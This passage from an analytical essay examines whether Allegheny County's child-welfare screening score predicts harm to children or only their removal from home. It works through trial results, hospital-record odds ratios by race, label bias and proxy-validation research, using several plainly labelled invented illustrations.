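All six measures fell, but none of the changes is significant at the usual 5% level. The change in the index is narrowly significant, though the researchers had specified only its components in advance, not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, with p-values up to 0.10. The estimated reduction in injuries has also shrunk, from 32% in the 2022 draft to 21% now. The evidence favors a real benefit of uncertain size. The trial is also not wholly separate from the Allegheny work, since it belongs to a research program led by Vaithianathan and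 Putnam-Hornstein.

It is less clear that the benefit came from the score's ability to pick out endangered children. Teams with access to the tool did not investigate high-scoring children more often, and their overall rate of investigation stayed at about 30%. They appear to have chosen better among children with similar scores, and their notes more often mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared workers from piecing together a family's history and freed them to think about the current allegation.

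This complicates Vaithianathan's second conclusion, that agencies might reduce harm by intervening more with children at high risk of placement. Even when a high score correctly identifies a child in danger, another investigation may not help, especially if the family has just had one. When teams could see the scores, the children they screened out with a score of 20 had a harm index only about 0.1 standard deviations above the control-group average. Grimon and Mills concluded that requiring investigation of the highest scorers would have added little to what workers achieved by using the scores at their discretion.

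## The case that the study left the question open

Reported children with high placement scores had more recorded injuries than those with low scores. That can be true even if placement is a poor stand-in for harm. Some of the county's own figures are also much weaker than the 2020 results.

### Whether hospital records are independent of child protection

Emergency doctors take part in the process that leads to decisions about removing children from home, though they do not make those decisions. They have a duty to report a "reasonable suspicion" of maltreatment, and *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* discusses this duty alongside evidence of racial bias in how doctors carry it out. Medical staff made reports on 11.2% of the 7.5 million American children reported to child protection agencies in 2022, according to Pac, Glied and colleagues (2026), in *Medicaid claims alone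 have high sensitivity but low specificity*. An injury can therefore cause a referral, which may also raise the child's later scores because Version 2 counts past referrals.

Abuse codes are less independent of the child protection agency than other injury codes. Pac and colleagues noted that either a clinician or the agency may have confirmed the abuse behind such a code. If the agency confirmed it, the hospital record partly repeats the agency's own finding. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explained in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that investigators in Allegheny County may also gather medical information on a child. If a family's long record made an investigation more likely, and investigators sent children for examinations, high-scoring children would have more recorded abuse partly because they were examined more often.

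Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, argued that confounding could affect the hospital study's associations, since the agency would probably intervene once it considered a family high-risk. The direction of the effect is hard to know, because successful help would have weakened the association, while extra medical examinations would have strengthened it.

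Doctors' suspicions also vary with the family. Salimi-Jazi, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Child Abuse Identification and Inpatient Treatment*, studied an estimated 634,000 hospital admissions of American children with traumatic injuries, in five sample years from 2006 to 2019. About 2% had a code for suspected abuse. The odds of having this code were 1.75 times as high for Black children as for white children. After the researchers adjusted for age, injury severity, income, insurance and type of hospital, this odds ratio fell to 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.17. They suggested that clinicians may have a lower threshold for suspecting abuse in Black children, though they had no independent measure of how many children had suffered abuse.

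Insurance made a bigger difference than race. With the other factors held constant, the odds of a suspected-abuse code were one-third as high for privately insured children as for children on Medicaid. Medicaid is public insurance for people with low incomes, so the gap could reflect more abuse among poorer children, more suspicion of their parents, or both. The Allegheny score also draws on signs of poverty. Version 1 used public-benefit records, and Version 2 includes whether Medicaid paid for the child's birth. If poverty raises both the score and doctors' suspicion, a child who is in no danger may receive both a high score and a suspected-abuse code.

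Still, these biases look too small to explain a tenfold gap in abuse injuries. The adjusted racial difference is only 10%. Between 70% and 80% of children who come into contact with the child-welfare system are on Medicaid, so insurance differs little among referred children. The other two outcomes in the 2020 study also depend less on suspicion. A doctor records a broken arm as an injury whatever she thinks of the parents, and she can record self-harm without deciding whether anyone abused the child. Both outcomes were also far more common in the top group.

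Results from Pac and colleagues also suggest that abuse codes reflect real danger. They matched New York children who had a code for abuse or neglect with children of the same race, sex and county who had none. In the following year, children with a code were 4.3 times as likely to have an injury-related emergency visit. They were also three times as likely to die within five years, although this estimate is based on only 36 deaths in one group and 33 in the other.

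Timing is still a problem because a hospital can report a family after any kind of injury. A fair test therefore has to count only encounters that came after the referral.

### The county's weaker odds ratios

Vaithianathan and colleagues had published such a test in April 2019, more than a year before the *JAMA Pediatrics* paper. They paired Version 2 scores with hospital encounters in four ways, using either the child's highest score or the score from a random referral, and counting either all encounters or only later ones. Pairing a random referral with later encounters is the fairest method, because it counts only encounters that came after the score and does not favor children who had many chances to score high. The developers graphed all four sets of results. The numbers they reported are odds ratios for encounters after a referral, comparing referrals that met the high-risk protocol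 with all others (95% confidence intervals in brackets).

| Encounter after referral | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury of any cause | 1.73 (1.67 to 1.80) | 1.41 (1.35 to 1.48) | 1.89 (1.79 to 2.00) |
| Abuse injury | 1.46 (1.34 to 1.59) | 1.23 (1.10 to 1.37) | 1.60 (1.41 to 1.83) |
| Suicide | 1.71 (1.48 to 1.97) | 1.30 (1.05 to 1.60) | 2.23 (1.83 to 2.72) |
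| Cancer | 1.23 (0.95 to 1.61) | 0.90 (0.61 to 1.32) | 1.68 (1.16 to 2.43) |

The odds ratio of 1.46 for abuse injury is much smaller than the roughly tenfold difference reported in 2020, partly because the 2019 comparison is coarser. The 2020 rates leave out everyone between the top 5% and the bottom 50%. In the 2019 comparison, the high-risk protocol group combines children who score 20 with children who score 18 or 19, and apparently with lower-scoring siblings on the same referral. The comparison group contains everyone else, including children who score as high as 17.

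Combining scores into broad groups can make the difference in injury rates look smaller. Suppose, as an invented example, that the rate of abuse injury is 0.2 per 100 for scores of 1 to 10, 0.5 for scores of 11 to 17, 1.0 for scores of 18 and 19, and 2.0 for a score of 20. The rate in the top group is ten times the rate in the bottom group. But if children who score 18 or more average 1.3 and all the others average 0.3, the ratio between these broader groups is only about four.

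Four is still well above 1.46, and the confidence interval hints at another reason for the difference. Let $a$ and $c$ be the numbers of high-risk and other child-referrals that were followed by an abuse injury. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio must be at least $\sqrt{1/a + 1/c}$. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.0436, and since $1/a + 1/c$ can never be less than $4/(a+c)$,

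$$a + c \ge \frac{4}{0.0436^2} \approx 2{,}100.$$

The developers did not make this calculation. It implies that an abuse injury followed more than 2.5% of the 82,211 child-referrals, whereas in 2020 even the top group had a rate of 2.0%. The 2019 analysis may have counted the same injured child once for every earlier referral, since the 82,211 child-referrals involved only 46,507 children. It may also have defined abuse injury more broadly. Salimi-Jazi and colleagues left general assault codes out of their measure because they could not separate attacks by adults from attacks by other children. If the developers included those codes, fights between teenagers would have diluted the result. The public documents do not show which explanation is right or fully reconcile 1.46 with a tenfold difference.

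The pattern across outcomes also changed. In 2020, the gap was much wider for abuse injuries than for injuries in general, but in the 2019 figures abuse injuries had the smallest odds ratio of the three injury outcomes.

The result for cancer, the placebo outcome, is also less reassuring for non-Black children. Vaithianathan and colleagues saw no strong correlation between cancer and the score, and took this to suggest that the tool was identifying children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only". The odds ratio for all children together is 1.23, which is compatible with no association, but for non-Black children it is 1.68, slightly higher than their odds ratio for abuse injury. This suggests that better record linkage or heavier use of the hospital may have raised the cancer figures for high-scoring non-Black children, and could have inflated their injury ratios too.

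Chance is a serious alternative explanation. Childhood cancer is rare, and if one sick child with several referrals is counted several times, the confidence interval is too narrow. The 2020 study found no association with cancer. The 2019 figures also support the developers on the main point, since high-risk referrals were followed by more encounters for all three injury outcomes. But in those figures, which use the threshold where the county acts, the score is much less discriminating than in the 2020 rates.

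### Whether the tool shows that white children are under-protected

All three injury odds ratios are larger for non-Black children than for Black children, and the gap is widest for suicide. When the 2020 study produced a similar pattern, Vaithianathan inferred that agencies might be under-protecting white children. A ratio within one racial group cannot show this, because it compares high-scoring white children with low-scoring white children, not with Black children who have the same score.

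Suppose that high-scoring white children have eight times the injury rate of low-scoring white children, and that the ratio for Black children is four. Both rows of invented rates below fit those ratios.

| Injuries per 100 children | White, low score | White, high score | Black, low score | Black, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children in more danger | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| White children in more danger | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

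High-scoring Black children have twice the injury rate of high-scoring white children if the upper row is true, and half the rate if the lower row is true. Only the injury rates for each race at each score would show which row is true.

Vaithianathan and colleagues compared how often a high-risk flag was followed by placement for Black and non-Black children. They found a slight difference, which they read as a sign that the model was scoring non-Black children too high relative to Black children. That suggests white children were not under-protected, though the comparison relies on placement, the disputed label. They published no equivalent comparison for injuries.

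There are several possible reasons for the lower ratios among Black children. If doctors suspect abuse more readily in Black children, including those with low scores, the rate in the low-scoring group rises and the ratio falls. That would not explain the gap for suicide. Placement may also follow danger less closely in Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study by Baron and others, which found that among calls about children with the same potential for future maltreatment, those about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care. A model trained on decisions like these would give some Black children high scores for reasons that have little to do with injury. It could still predict placement well, and Version 2 predicts placement almost as well for Black children as for others (an area under the curve of 74.4%, against 77.4%).

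The better evidence for Vaithianathan's view comes from screening decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues examined Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2020. Before the county introduced the tool, staff were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child with the same estimated risk of future maltreatment. The overall racial gap in screening had been 11 points, and introducing the tool reduced it by 3.3 points. So white children probably did receive less attention at the same level of risk. But neither this study nor the hospital records can settle how many investigations the county ought to make, so they can't show whether white families received too little protection or Black families too much investigation.

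### Ranking by danger or by likelihood of removal

Eubanks's original objection was that the model predicts what the agency and the courts will do. A correlation between the model's scores and injuries does not rule this out. For example, the children in two families could face the same risk of injury. One family has relied on public services for years, so the county has a long file on it, and caseworkers and judges who read the file are more inclined to remove the children. The other family has had the same troubles but paid privately for help. A model that predicts placement accurately will rank the first family higher.

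Even so, its scores can predict injury across the whole population. The table describes 1,000 invented families, in order of their chance of placement.

| Families | Number | Chance of placement | Chance of injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little danger, few records | 400 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Serious danger, few records | 100 | 15% | 3% |
| Little danger, many records | 200 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Serious danger, many records | 300 | 50% | 3% |

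The top half of this ranking has twice the injury rate of the bottom half, and the highest group has six times the rate of the lowest. A hospital study would correctly report that the score predicts injury, even though the score ranks 200 families in little danger above 100 families whose children are six times as likely to be injured.

Statisticians use the term label bias for this kind of mismatch, where the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) showed that when labels are biased, adding variables to a model can make it worse at predicting the true outcome. Their example is two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer offenses, because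 each offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Adding the neighborhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime.

They also proved a general condition. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the proxy, $X$ the information already in the model, and $Z$ an additional variable. The larger model predicts $\hat{Y}_{X,Z} = \mathbb{E}[Y' \mid X, Z]$. If

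$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z},\, Y \mid X) \le 0,$$

then leaving out $Z$ gives predictions of $Y$ that are at least as accurate, as measured by mean squared error. The condition covers the two families above. If public-service records say nothing more about injury once the other facts are known, the covariance is zero, and any change they make to the predicted chance of placement only adds error to the prediction of injury.

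Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that this effect can appear in practice. Using a synthetic copy of real patient records, they trained two models to predict medical costs as a proxy for medical need. The smaller model, which left out past costs and demographics, identified more high-need patients at every program size. The Allegheny developers could run a similar test by removing groups of records from their model and checking whether the scores then predict injuries better, but their 2019 report doesn't include one.

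Research on proxy labels also offers the best defense of the hospital study. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommended training a model on one proxy and checking its predictions against other outcomes that experts consider reasonable signs of the same underlying problem. For child welfare, it listed hospitalization as a candidate. The predictions should correlate with related outcomes and not with unrelated ones, and the developers tested this using injuries as the related outcome and cancer as the unrelated one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) likewise treated agreement across several proxies as evidence of validity.

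Such agreement is most convincing when the proxies have different flaws. Placement and abuse codes may share a flaw if caseworkers and doctors are both quicker to suspect poor parents, so self-harm and deaths are better checks. But even a score that passed every check could treat the two families differently. Guerdan and colleagues describe the Oracle Test, a thought experiment proposed by a group that included Alexandra Chouldechova, later a co-author of the hospital study. The test is to imagine that a model predicts its label perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. A perfect version of the Allegheny model would predict exactly which children the courts were going to remove, and the family with the thicker file would still score higher.

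The chance of placement is also far higher than the chance of recorded harm. At a score of 20, the chance of placement is about 55%, while the chance of a recorded abuse injury in the top group is 2%. The high-risk flag is also more strongly associated with placement than with abuse injury. Its odds ratio for placement is about six, calculated from the placement rates that Vaithianathan and colleagues reported for screened-in referrals, compared with 1.46 for abuse injury. The true rate of harm among high-scoring children is surely above 2%, but hospital records cannot show how far above.

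The tool's designers and its critics agree that the score predicts removal from home. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, describe the score as the risk that a child will be removed if the referral is screened in, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also calls it a prediction of removal. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, however, describes it on its current web page as a likelihood of harm. The hospital evidence does not support that wording. The county could fairly reply that screeners see a rank from 1 to 20, not a percentage, and that a rank can be useful without being a probability of harm. But a screener who thinks a 20 means that harm is likely has more reason to defer to the score than one who knows it means that removal is likely.
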